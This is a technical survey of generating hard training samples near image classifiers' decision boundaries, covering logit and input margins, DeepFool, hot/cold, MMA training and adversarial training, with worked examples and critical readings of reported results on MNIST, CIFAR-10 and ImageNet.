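# Generating hard training samples near class decision boundaries to improve image classifiers

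## Decision boundaries, margins and hard training samples

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog". Most are neural networks, which engineers train on labelled pictures by adjusting the network's numerical weights until its outputs agree with the labels. How well the network handles new pictures depends a good deal on its training set. Many training pictures contribute almost nothing once training is well under way, because the network already classifies them easily. One family of methods therefore makes harder pictures by using a trained network to alter its own training images until the network can barely separate the true class from the nearest wrong class. These methods then add the altered images to the training set under their original labels. Some change individual pixels. Others rotate, bend or partly erase the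 image, train a second network to choose the changes, or have a generative model produce new pictures.

Most of the experiments use four public datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows ten kinds of clothing. CIFAR-10 has colour images of ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each 32 by 32 pixels, according to Batra's lecture slides for *CS 4803 / 7643*. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Good networks misclassify fewer than 1% of the MNIST test digits, so a gain on the full dataset is a fraction of a percentage point and is weak evidence that a method will work on photographs.

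### From logits to a margin

A classifier with ten classes outputs ten raw scores, called logits, for each image. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of an image with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials are about 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, so the probabilities are about 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The classifier predicts the most probable class, chicken, which is also the class with the largest logit because the exponential preserves the order of the scores.

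To a classifier, a 28-by-28 greyscale image is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Each class has the highest score, or logit, in some region of that space. The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score. A point where cat and dog tie but chicken scores higher is not on the boundary. If every logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, the boundaries are flat. Networks with hidden layers can have curved boundaries, whose shape is usually too complex to write down explicitly.

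The logit margin measures how far an image is from such a tie in terms of scores. It is the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes:

$$m = z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j$$

where $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$ and $y$ is the true class. If the picture above really shows a chicken, the nearest wrong class by score is cat, and the margin is 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2. Chicken is then $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, times as probable as cat. If the same picture shows a dog, the margin is 0.3 − 2.2 = −1.9. A negative margin means an error, and zero puts the image on the boundary.

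The input margin measures distance in pixel space. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the length of the "shortest successful perturbation", the smallest change to the input that makes the classifier predict a wrong class. The size of a change depends on the norm used, such as $\ell_\infty$, which is the largest change to any one pixel, or $\ell_2$, which is the square root of the summed squared changes. Finding the exact minimum for a neural network is intractable in general. A search that finds a successful perturbation gives only an upper limit on the margin, since a smaller one may exist.

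An approximation connects the two margins. As Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, set it out, the distance to the boundary with a wrong class $j$ is roughly

$$\frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j \rVert}$$

The numerator is the true class's lead in score over the competing class. The denominator is how fast this lead can shrink as the pixels change. For $\ell_\infty$ distances, it is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the gradient difference. The formula is exact when the boundary is flat and only a local approximation when it is curved.

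The wrong class with the highest score may therefore not have the nearest boundary. In the chicken example, cat trails the top score by 1.2 and dog by 1.9. Suppose the lead over cat can shrink by 2 per unit of change and the lead over dog by 4. The boundary with cat is then 0.6 away, and the boundary with dog is 0.475 away.

A large logit margin is not evidence that a sample is far from the decision boundary. Multiplying all the weights and biases of the last layer by ten makes every logit margin ten times larger without moving the boundary. Close probabilities describe only the classifier's scores, so an experimenter who uses them to report that samples lie near the boundary still has to measure the distance separately.

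A classifier's boundary also differs from the true boundary between the classes. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) set out to create hard samples near the true boundary in TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Because the location of that boundary is unknown, the experiments moved images toward a trained model's boundary, in the hope that this would also bring them closer to the true one. All methods guided by a classifier's scores depend on this in some form. An altered digit that lies exactly on the network's boundary between 4 and 9 can still be an obvious 4 to any person, or it can have become a 9, in which case its old label is wrong.

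### Why samples near the boundary change a classifier more

Training usually lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class. For the chicken picture, the loss is 0.37. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the label, which is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10) for a label of (0, 1, 0). A training step moves the logits in the opposite direction, so it raises the chicken logit and lowers the other two, cat more than dog.

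The size of that correction depends on the total probability assigned to the wrong classes. With two classes and logit margin $m$, this probability is $1/(1+e^m)$, which is about 0.0009 at a margin of 7, 0.23 at 1.2, and one half on the boundary. Ding and colleagues show that the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the network's weights equals the gradient of a smoothed logit-margin loss multiplied by this same probability. Other things being equal, about 550 samples at a margin of 7 would move the weights as much as one sample on the boundary. This is the main intuition for making hard samples. Ding and colleagues also give a theorem on how training at the nearest boundary point widens the input margin.

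The gradient factor keeps rising past the decision boundary and approaches 1 for images that the network confidently misclassifies, including some that are mislabeled. A large gradient therefore shows that a sample strongly influences training, but not that it is useful. Two near-identical boundary samples also provide little more information than one.

In *LiBaGS*, Moturu, Goldenberg and Taati (2026) address these objections with a method that selects synthetic samples that lie near the boundary, resemble real data, and fall where real data are sparse. In one test, they trained a classifier to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, using only 25 real images per class and candidates generated by Stable Diffusion. The classifier reached 80.4% accuracy without synthetic images, 81.6% with candidates chosen by their method, and 81.2% with the same number chosen at random. So about two thirds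 of the gain came from simply having more images, and the remaining 0.4 points are small compared with the spread of about 1.6 points between runs. Choosing only the most uncertain candidates, without the other criteria, gave 80.8%, which was worse than choosing at random.

Results differed on their toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, where they deliberately left a hole in the training data near the boundary. Accuracy rose from 88.6% to 93.0% with random candidates, and to about 94.4% both with the full method and with uncertainty alone. Boundary samples seem to help when the training set lacks them. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real dataset has such holes and whether a generator can fill them with valid images.

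### Finding hard samples and making them

The idea that a few hard examples determine the decision boundary is older than deep learning. In *Support-Vector Networks*, Cortes and Vapnik (1995) described a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. When the classes are separable, only the training points at the edge of the gap, called support vectors, determine the boundary. Deleting all the other points would not move it. Cortes and Vapnik reported that in real problems the support vectors could be as little as 3% of the training data.

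Object detection researchers had a more practical reason to look for hard examples. A detector that scans an image for faces examines far more background regions than faces, by up to 100,000 to one according to *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016). The paper traces the standard remedy, now called hard negative mining, to Sung and Poggio in the mid-1990s. The remedy is to train the detector, add the pieces of background that set off false alarms to the training set, and train again. The paper's own version does this at every training step. It computes the loss on all of roughly 4,000 candidate regions from two images, removes near-duplicates, and updates the network using only the 128 remaining regions with the highest loss. With one mid-sized network, this raised mean average precision, the usual score for detectors,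 by 2.4 points over a hand-set sampling rule.

A great advantage of mining is that the samples are real and their labels are as good as those in the rest of the dataset. But mining can only find hard samples that are already in the dataset. A detector has an almost endless supply of background to mine, whereas a classifier with 1,000 labelled digits soon runs out of hard ones.

The usual way to get more training images is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing images to the training set. Typical alterations are small shifts, rotations, crops, colour changes and erasing a patch. Each copy keeps the original's label, on the assumption that the alteration does not change the class. This assumption can fail, for example when a 6 is turned upside down and becomes a 9.

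Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik (1996), in *Incorporating invariances in support vector learning machines*, combined augmentation with the search for hard examples by transforming the support vectors. Walder and Lovell describe the method in *Homogenised Virtual Support Vector Machines*. It trains a support vector machine, extracts its support vectors, and shifts or rotates them in ways that do not affect the class. It then trains a new machine on the originals and the copies together. Shifts of one pixel yield eight copies of each digit. DeCoste and Schölkopf (2002), in *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines*, reported the lowest MNIST test error of the time with machines that incorporate such invariances. The copies start from points near the boundary, but the method does not choose the direction of the shift relative to the boundary, so a digit may move toward it or away from it.

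Random changes to ordinary training images rarely produce errors. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, generated a million new digits by applying small geometric distortions and noise to MNIST, and tested them on three trained copies of LeNet, an early convolutional network. The networks misclassified about 2.2% of them. This figure understates the number of hard samples because it excludes digits that the networks classified correctly but with little confidence. Still, random augmentation mostly produces images that the network already handles well.

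The alternative is to use the network's own gradients to work out the change. Training computes how the loss varies with each weight. The same backward calculation can hold the weights fixed and compute how the loss varies with each pixel, which shows which pixels to alter, and in which direction, to make the image harder. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used such gradients to search for the smallest pixel change that would make a network output a chosen wrong class. They found such a change for every image they tried, usually too faint to notice, and named the altered images adversarial examples. They also compared their method to hard negative mining and called ordinary random deformations "statistically inefficient".

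Szegedy et al. (2013), in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, brought the MNIST test error of a small network below 1.2% in their first attempt to train on adversarial examples. A network of that size reached 1.6% with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and about 1.3% with carefully tuned dropout, which switches off random units during training. The error fell only when they also generated altered versions of the outputs of the network's inner layers, so the result is weak evidence that altered images help on their own. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a faster way to generate adversarial examples and lowered the MNIST test error of another network by training on them. Saberi and Faghih (2020), in *Self-Competitive Neural Networks*, later used gradients to choose rotations, warps and erasures instead of changes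 to pixel values.

### Kinds of robustness

Hard samples may improve clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images) or robust accuracy (accuracy when a stated attack alters each test image within a stated limit). Three kinds of alteration matter for the methods here. An attacker may change many pixels slightly, under a limit on the $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ norm. Geometric changes such as rotations and shifts move the content of the image, and robust accuracy against them is called spatial robustness. Common corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, arise without an attacker and are not chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses.

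Better accuracy under one kind of image change does not establish better accuracy under another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks that made no errors on training digits with random noise of standard deviation 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The same networks misclassified every digit after adversarial changes with average sizes of only 0.058 and 0.065. Random noise almost never points in the few directions in which the decision boundary is close.

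Geometric changes fall outside pixel limits for a different reason. Shifting a white stroke on a black background by one pixel flips the pixels along its edge from black to white, although the digit looks the same. Rozsa and colleagues note that a single such pixel on a strong edge is enough to maximize the $\ell_\infty$ distance. Training a network against every pixel change within a small limit therefore doesn't train it against most one-pixel shifts.

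Even when attacks only change pixels, a classifier that resists one attack may fail against another. Brooks and colleagues warn that training on the output of a single attack can overfit to it, which is why researchers now commonly test with AutoAttack, a set of four different attacks. Brooks and colleagues also note that adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean images, so robust accuracy alone does not show how much clean accuracy was lost.

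## How a sample is steered to the boundary with its nearest wrong class

To move a training image to the decision boundary, an engineer freezes the weights of a trained classifier, picks a wrong class, and changes the image until that class's score equals the true class's score. If the weights weren't frozen, gradient descent could make the scores equal by moving the boundary to the image. The engineer unfreezes the weights to train the classifier on the changed image.

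The engineer can change the pixels directly, or change the parameters of some alteration, such as the angle of a rotation. Let $x' = T(x;\phi)$ be the altered image and $\phi$ the parameters. For any loss $L$ computed from the network's output, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\phi L = \left(\frac{\partial x'}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{x'} L$$

A backward pass through the frozen network gives $\nabla_{x'} L$, the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. The term in brackets is the rate at which each pixel changes with the parameters, so the alteration must be differentiable, as Saberi and Faghih's manipulators are. For a rotation, $\phi$ is a single angle, and the sign of the gradient shows which way to turn the image. Rotation moves the image along only one curve in pixel space, which may never meet the boundary, while unrestricted pixel changes can move it in any direction.

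### A loss with its minimum at a chosen point

Saberi and Faghih write the stopping point into the loss. They give the altered image a mixed target, with weight 1 on the true class $y$ and weight $\alpha$ on the nearest wrong class $w$, by which they mean the wrong class with the highest score. The cross-entropy with this target is

$$L = -\log p_y - \alpha \log p_w$$

where $p_y$ and $p_w$ are the softmax probabilities of the two classes. The first term falls as the true class becomes more probable, and the second falls as the wrong class does. To find the balance, suppose that these two classes share all the probability, so that $p_w = 1 - p_y$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

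$$-\frac{1}{p_y} + \frac{\alpha}{1-p_y} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_y = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}$$

This is a minimum because the loss grows without limit as either probability approaches zero. Any probability on a third class raises the loss. Even if third classes keep a fixed share, the best split of the remainder is 1 to $\alpha$, so the logit margin at the minimum is always $\log(p_y/p_w) = -\log\alpha$.

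| $\alpha$ | True class | Nearest wrong class | Logit margin | Where the minimum lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.69 | On the correct side |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | On the boundary |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | −0.69 | On the wrong side |

At $\alpha = 0$ only the ordinary training loss remains, and minimising it over the image makes the image easier.

The picture of a chicken has probabilities of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. The gradient with respect to the logits is the probabilities multiplied by $(1+\alpha)$, minus the target. For $\alpha = 1$ and a target of (1, 1, 0), this is about (−0.58, 0.38, 0.21). A descent step therefore tends to raise the cat logit and lower the other two. When cat and chicken each have a probability of 0.5 and dog has 0, the gradient is zero and the image stops changing.

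If the network already misclassifies an image, the runner-up class may be the true one, and a target built from the true class and the runner-up would put both weights on the same class. Saberi and Faghih use the top-scoring class instead. Whether or not the image is misclassified, the chosen class is therefore the highest-scoring one other than the true class. With $\alpha = 1$, an image that scores 0.2 for the true class and 0.7 for a wrong one moves back toward a tie between the two, so the procedure makes badly misclassified images easier. The equations rank the classes by their scores on the altered image, so the wrong class can change during the process.

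The paper calls $\alpha$ a "strength rate" and reports no value for it, so readers cannot tell whether the minimum lay on the boundary, short of it or beyond it. In the illustrated samples, a handwritten 2 ended up classified as an 8 and a T-shirt as a dress, while a CIFAR-10 image kept its correct label with less confidence. Readers cannot infer the position of the minimum from these results, because an image can end up on either side of the boundary, whatever the value of $\alpha$, if the optimiser stops early or takes too long a step, or if the manipulator cannot reach the minimum.

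The loss also has no term for the size of the alteration. A large distortion that ties the two class scores gets the same loss as a faint one that does so, so a low loss indicates that the scores are close but does not measure how much the image changed.

### DeepFool's linearised step

Distance is what Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard set out to minimise in *DeepFool* (2015). Their algorithm looks for the smallest pixel change that alters the network's prediction, and they derive it from a linear classifier, whose logits are $z_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$. A change $r$ brings class $k$ level with the true class $y$ when $(w_k - w_y)\cdot r = z_y - z_k$. The shortest such change points along $w_k - w_y$, at right angles to the boundary, and its length is

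$$d_k = \frac{|z_k - z_y|}{\lVert w_k - w_y \rVert}$$

This is the approximation that connects the logit margin with the input margin, here used to move the image. For a neural network, the gradients of the logits at the current image take the place of the weight vectors. DeepFool computes $d_k$ for every wrong class, picks the class with the smallest value, and moves the image by

$$r = \frac{|z_k - z_y|}{\lVert w_k - w_y \rVert^2}\,(w_k - w_y)$$

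The algorithm then recomputes the gradients at the new position and repeats until the prediction changes. It can choose a different wrong class at each step. Because the steps can converge to the boundary without crossing it, the algorithm finally multiplies the total change by 1.02. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three steps were usually enough. The version for $\ell_\infty$ distances changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down.

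DeepFool starts from the predicted class and does not use the true label. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that moving a misclassified image to the nearest boundary might correct the error. Anyone using DeepFool to make hard samples has to treat misclassified images separately.

DeepFool is a greedy algorithm, and its inventors give no guarantee that it finds the smallest change. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) measured how far it falls short. The shortest change should end on the boundary, so shrinking it even slightly should restore the original prediction. On a CIFAR-10 network, most of DeepFool's changes still altered the prediction until they had shrunk to about 90% of their length. The shortest change should also meet the boundary at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between the change and the perpendicular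 to the boundary should be 1. It was 0.89 for the small LeNet network but only 0.14 (an angle of about 82 degrees) for ResNet-18, a much deeper one.

The new algorithm adds one operation to DeepFool. After DeepFool crosses the boundary, the algorithm finds the direction perpendicular to the boundary at that point, keeps only the part of the total change that lies along it, and restarts DeepFool from the resulting point. This reduced the median $\ell_2$ length of the change from 0.26 to 0.09 on a wide CIFAR-10 network, using 25 gradient computations per image instead of 14, and from 0.31 to 0.09 on ImageNet. DeepFool samples do lie near the boundary, but on large networks they may have moved about three times as far as necessary, so the length of the change is a poor estimate of the input margin.

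Some uses need the boundary with a particular class, which may not be the nearest one. In *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018) wanted samples from many parts of a large network's boundary to train a small network to copy it. They minimise the score difference $z_y - z_k$ for a fixed wrong class $k$. DeepFool divides by the size of the gradient, so a small gradient can produce a huge step. Heo and colleagues instead make the step length proportional to the score difference plus a small constant. The steps shrink as the two scores get closer, and the constant moves the image across the boundary. They stop when the score difference first changes sign, and discard the sample if a third class scores higher than both or the search reaches its step limit.

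### Nearest by score or by distance

Suppose a linear classifier gives an image a logit of 3 for its true class, 2 for class a and 1 for class b. The weight vectors of a and the true class differ by a vector of norm 0.5, and those of b and the true class by one of norm 4. The distances are

$$d_a = \frac{3-2}{0.5} = 2, \qquad d_b = \frac{3-1}{4} = 0.5$$

Class a is the runner-up by score, but the boundary with b is four times closer. DeepFool would go to b.

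The mixed-target loss would select a and would also lower the probability of b, which it treats as a third class. If the two weight differences are at right angles and $\alpha$ is 1, the first small gradient step on the pixels lowers b's logit, relative to the true class's, more than 20 times as much as it raises a's, so the image at first moves away from its closest boundary, the one with b.

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) uses this ratio of score gap to gradient difference to choose which classes to attack. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. MALT instead computes the ratio for the 100 highest-scoring classes and targets the nine with the smallest ratios. On robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and on several more. For two ImageNet photographs on which AutoAttack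 failed, the classes that MALT successfully targeted ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. These two examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the rankings disagree, only that the disagreement can be large on real photographs.

The last layer of a network is linear in the features that the earlier layers compute, so the distance formula is exact in feature space. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) show in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that if every pair of class weight vectors is equally far apart, all the denominators in the formula are the same. The two rankings then agree, and the wrong class with the highest score has the closest boundary. This result carries over to pixel space only if the earlier layers preserve the order of the distances.

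Ngnawé and colleagues also compared logit margins with estimated input margins on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using networks trained to resist attacks. The correlation was strong for most networks, reaching 0.86. The two exceptions were trained with methods that aim for wide input margins, one of them the max-margin adversarial training of Ding and colleagues. These results support using the logit margin to judge which images lie closer to the boundary in such networks. The comparison did not test which wrong class is closest to a given image or include ordinarily trained networks, which most augmentation methods start from.

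With ten classes, computing the distance ratio takes about one backward pass per class, so there is little reason to guess which wrong class is nearest. As a compromise, Heo and colleagues draw the wrong class at random, with probabilities proportional to those the network assigns to the wrong classes. In the example above, a would be drawn about 73% of the time and b about 27%. Over many samples, both boundaries get some coverage, though the draw still favours classes with high scores over those with nearby boundaries.

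### Bisection along a direction

Given a direction that leads out of the true class's region, a one-dimensional search can find where it crosses the boundary. The logit margin is positive at the original image and negative at some point further along that direction. Bisection evaluates the margin halfway between the two points, keeps the half in which the sign changes, and repeats. Ten rounds narrow the interval about a thousandfold, and each round needs only one forward pass.

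Ding and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD) to choose the direction in which to move an image. PGD is a standard attack that repeatedly alters the image to increase the loss while keeping the total change within a size limit. If the altered image is misclassified, they bisect between it and the original. If it is still classified correctly, they search farther along the same line, up to a maximum length. In both cases the sample ends where the margin is zero, so the attack's size limit no longer determines its final position. The search keeps PGD's direction, so a poor direction still gives a boundary point far from the original image.

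In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) show that searching along the gradient direction improves on a one-step linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. They trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, with each image reduced to 200 numbers. For each image, they used constrained minimisation to find the closest point where the two class probabilities are equal. The linear estimate of the distance to this point was too small by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and by 20 or more for some images further away. But following the estimate's direction until the probabilities were equal gave distances that averaged only 1.06 times the smallest possible. For 7% of the images, the line left the range of valid pixel values before it reached a boundary. The network was small and had two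 classes, and the low cosines on ResNet-18 suggest that a single gradient direction is a worse guide in larger networks.

Bisection can also run between two images that the network classifies differently. For two-class problems, *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) outlines a proof that this always yields boundary points, to within a set tolerance. With more classes, a search for the boundary between two particular classes can fail. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) bisects until the probabilities of the two chosen classes differ by less than 0.0001, and abandons the search if the midpoint falls into a third class. With a ResNet, the search succeeded for only 12.06% of random automobile-bird pairs from the CIFAR-10 training set.

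The logit margin avoids this failure. It compares the true class with the highest-scoring wrong class and varies continuously along the line, so it must pass through zero between a correctly classified image and a misclassified one. At that point, the true class may be tied with an unexpected class. If the line crosses the boundary several times, as Yousefzadeh and O'Leary saw for a minority of image pairs, bisection finds one crossing, which may not be the closest.

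Karimi and colleagues raised the success rate to 70.60% by choosing better endpoints. They trained one autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, to turn automobiles into similar images that the classifier labels as birds. A second autoencoder turned those images back into ones labelled as automobiles, and the researchers bisected between the two outputs. On the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, the autoencoders' outputs looked like real garments, but on CIFAR-10 they lost their colours. Midpoints between random Fashion-MNIST images showed a pair of trousers and a pullover overlaid, although the classifier's two probabilities matched just as closely. Nearly equal probabilities therefore do not show that an image still belongs to its labelled class.

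### Why maximising the loss overshoots

The simplest way to make an image harder is to raise the cross-entropy loss of its true class, $-\log p_y$, as far as a limit on the change allows. This loss keeps rising after the image crosses the boundary. With two classes and logit margin $m$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is 0.69 at the boundary and about 3.05 at a margin of −3. Its gradient also keeps growing past the boundary, so only the limit stops the image from moving further into the wrong class.

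No single limit on how far an image may be moved suits every image. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary took an image 0.178 from the decision boundary and minimised the loss for the wrong class under an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, which with two classes is the same as maximising the loss for the true class. The resulting image was 0.494 from the original, close to the limit, and the straight line between them crossed the boundary much earlier. Another image was 2.14 from the boundary, so no change within the same limit could cause the classifier to mislabel it.

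Overshooting matters for training because the altered images keep their original labels. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an example in which ten steps of PGD move points from two classes far into each other's regions, so the classifier has to fit opposite labels in the same place. In an 8-layer network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, an inner layer's outputs for the two classes were heavily mixed after 20 steps of PGD, but stayed mostly separate when the attack stopped at the first wrong prediction. The paper's method stops there, or optionally a few steps later, so its samples end just past the boundary without any bisection.

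Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks further on DeepFool's samples, with the changes at their original length or multiplied by two or three. The longer changes produced less robust networks. They attribute this to longer changes sometimes altering an image's true class, and they show a 1 that comes to look like a 7 as the change grows. They also gave a CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 11.5% five more passes through the training set, using only altered images. The error fell to 11.2% with DeepFool's samples but rose to 21.2% with samples from the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step to increase the loss. The step they used was long enough to cause errors on 90% of the images. The two kinds of sample differ in direction as well as length, so this comparison is weaker evidence about overshooting than the test with lengthened changes.

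## Small pixel changes that stop at the boundary, and why training on them widens the margin

Doubling or tripling DeepFool's changes made networks less robust, but a much smaller overshoot can help. Rozsa and colleagues trained digit classifiers on images whose pixel changes ended 5% past the decision boundary. These networks made fewer errors on altered digits than networks trained on images whose changes ended at the boundary.

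Their method, called hot/cold, moves an image toward a chosen wrong class $t$ (the "hot" class) and away from the true class $y$ (the "cold" one). It gives the hot logit a weight of $|z_t|$, the cold logit a weight of $-z_y$ and every other logit a weight of zero. Propagating these weights back through the network to the pixels gives the direction

$$\eta = |z_t|\,\nabla_x z_t - z_y\,\nabla_x z_y$$

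DeepFool weights the two gradients equally, which gives the shortest route to a flat boundary. Hot/cold usually gives more weight to leaving the true class, because that class tends to have the larger logit, so its route is somewhat longer than necessary. For the picture with logits of 2.2 for chicken and 1.0 for cat, the chicken gradient gets 2.2 times the weight of the cat gradient. The advantage of hot/cold is variety, since each of the nine wrong digits gives a different direction and one image can yield nine altered copies. Along each direction, a line search followed by bisection finds the point where the prediction changes. Multiplying the change by 1.05 then takes the image slightly past that point.

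A larger change is more likely to alter the true class, so Rozsa and colleagues keep only images that still resemble the original. Their similarity score first aligns the altered image with the original, so that a small shift or rotation lowers the score only slightly. It then compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and averages the results, with a score of 1 for identical images. This reduces the risk of changing the class but does not check the label, so a 1 that has turned into a 7 may still closely resemble the original. On MNIST, networks trained only on the most similar images made more errors on both ordinary and altered digits than networks trained on images of intermediate similarity.

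In the main experiment, Rozsa and colleagues started with three trained copies of LeNet. They fine-tuned each copy three times on each kind of altered image and averaged the error rates.

| Images added to training | Error on MNIST test digits | Error on altered digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.937% | 64.21% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.790% | 31.06% |
| One million randomly transformed digits | 0.697% | 48.35% |
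| Hot/cold, ending at the boundary | 0.683% | 21.10% |
| Hot/cold, ending 5% past the boundary | 0.673% | 14.85% |

On ordinary digits, the hard samples did no better than random variety. The difference between 0.673% and 0.697% is two or three digits out of 10,000, which Rozsa and colleagues say is not statistically significant. However, the hard samples used about 340,000 images instead of a million. An even smaller set of 37,663 images, altered along the raw gradient of the loss, also reached 0.697%. Some of the gain over the original networks may come from longer training, because those networks had 10,000 training iterations and the fine-tuned ones had 20,000 more.

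Harder training samples made a clear difference on altered digits, since training on a million random transformations still left an error of 48.35%. But the test favoured hot/cold training, because its 70,000 images were of fourteen kinds, twelve of which came from hot/cold directions. Rozsa and colleagues generated all the test images from the original networks and did not attack the fine-tuned networks afresh, so an error of 14.85% does not mean a robust accuracy of about 85%. The two hot/cold rows are the most informative comparison, because they use the same directions and about the same number of images. Training on images that ended 5% past the boundary cut the error by about six points, although two of the fourteen kinds of test image also overshot the boundary, which helped the network trained this way.

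Rozsa and colleagues also fine-tuned GoogLeNet, a larger network, on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images plus about 250,000 hot/cold images with a similarity above 0.99. The fine-tuned network's top-scoring class was wrong for 30.55% of the validation images. They report a gain of 0.000207 percentage points per added image, which cannot be right because 250,000 images would then add about 52 points. They did not train a network on the same number of additional images of another kind, so the experiment cannot show whether any gain came from the added images' hardness or their variety.

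### Why lowering the loss at the boundary moves it away

Ding and colleagues give a theoretical reason for training at the boundary. For an image $x$ that the network classifies correctly, let $\delta^*$ be the shortest change that brings it to the boundary, so the logit margin at $x+\delta^*$ is zero. If a training step raises the logit margin at that point slightly above zero, the point now lies inside the true class's region, so the boundary has moved outward past it.

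The input margin grows only if the training step does not bring the boundary closer somewhere else. Before the step, every change shorter than $\delta^*$ had a positive logit margin. The step raises this margin for changes close to $\delta^*$, and for the others the margin is large enough to stay positive after a small step. The shortest successful change is therefore longer than before.

For smooth networks, Ding and colleagues calculate how fast the input margin $d$ grows as the weights $\theta$ change. Written with the logit margin $m$ and $\ell_2$ distances, their result is

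$$\nabla_\theta d = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, m(x+\delta^*)}{\lVert \nabla_x\, m(x+\delta^*) \rVert_2}$$

If the logit margin changes by 2 per unit of distance near the boundary point, and a training step raises it by 0.1 at that point, the boundary moves about 0.05 further from the image. In the formula, the input margin depends on the weights only through the logit margin at the nearest boundary point, so a sample anywhere else would work less well.

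Most networks use units with kinks, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm has kinks too. For these cases, Ding and colleagues prove only that some change to the weights both lowers the loss at the boundary point and widens the input margin. Both results assume that the nearest boundary point is unique. If two boundary points are equally near, pushing one away leaves the margin unchanged. The theorem also covers only one image, but training adjusts the same weights for all images. According to Brooks and colleagues, Xu and colleagues later found that widening one image's margin can narrow another's.

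Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training applies the theorem. At each step, it trains on misclassified images unaltered. For each correctly classified image, it searches for the nearest boundary point, starting from the distance at which it last found one. If the distance is below a threshold, $d_{\max}$, it trains on both the original and a copy shifted to the boundary point, with weights of one third and two thirds. For images with wider margins, it uses only the originals, so training concentrates on the narrow margins.

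The boundary copies do not lie exactly on the boundary. Ding and colleagues found the gradients of the plain logit margin unstable, so they replaced it with a smoothed version that compares the true class with all the wrong classes together. The smoothed margin is zero where the true class has a probability of one half. If two or more wrong classes share the other half, the true class still leads and the copy stops short of the boundary. With ten classes, the remaining logit margin is largest when all nine wrong classes tie, at $\log 9$ (about 2.2). When the copies stop short, training raises a lower bound on the input margin.

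### When the limit is smaller or larger than the margin

Standard adversarial training searches within a fixed distance of each image for the point with the highest loss, then trains the model to lower the loss there. Its effect on an image depends on whether that distance is smaller or larger than the image's input margin.

Suppose the limit is 8/255 and the input margin is 12/255, where pixel values run from 0 to 255. The network classifies every point within the limit correctly, and the lowest logit margin among these points is, say, 0.5. Training raises that minimum, which moves the nearest point with a logit margin of 0.5 farther from the image. The boundary is farther away than this point, so the point's distance is a lower bound on the input margin, and training increases that bound.

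Now suppose the input margin is only 3/255. The worst point within the limit lies beyond the boundary and has a logit margin of, say, −2. Training pushes the nearest point with a logit margin of −2 farther from the image. This raises an upper bound on the input margin, but the boundary itself may move outward, stay where it is or move closer to the image. Training acts directly on the boundary only when the limit equals the input margin.

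Ding and colleagues checked this by measuring the input margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images after every pass through the training set. They compared MMA training with standard adversarial training at an $\ell_2$ limit of 2.5. Both widened the margins on average, but 37.8% of the images had a margin below 0.05 at the end of standard adversarial training, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. Standard adversarial training also pushed some margins above 2.5, further than its limit required. It mostly helped images that were already easy, as the theory predicts.

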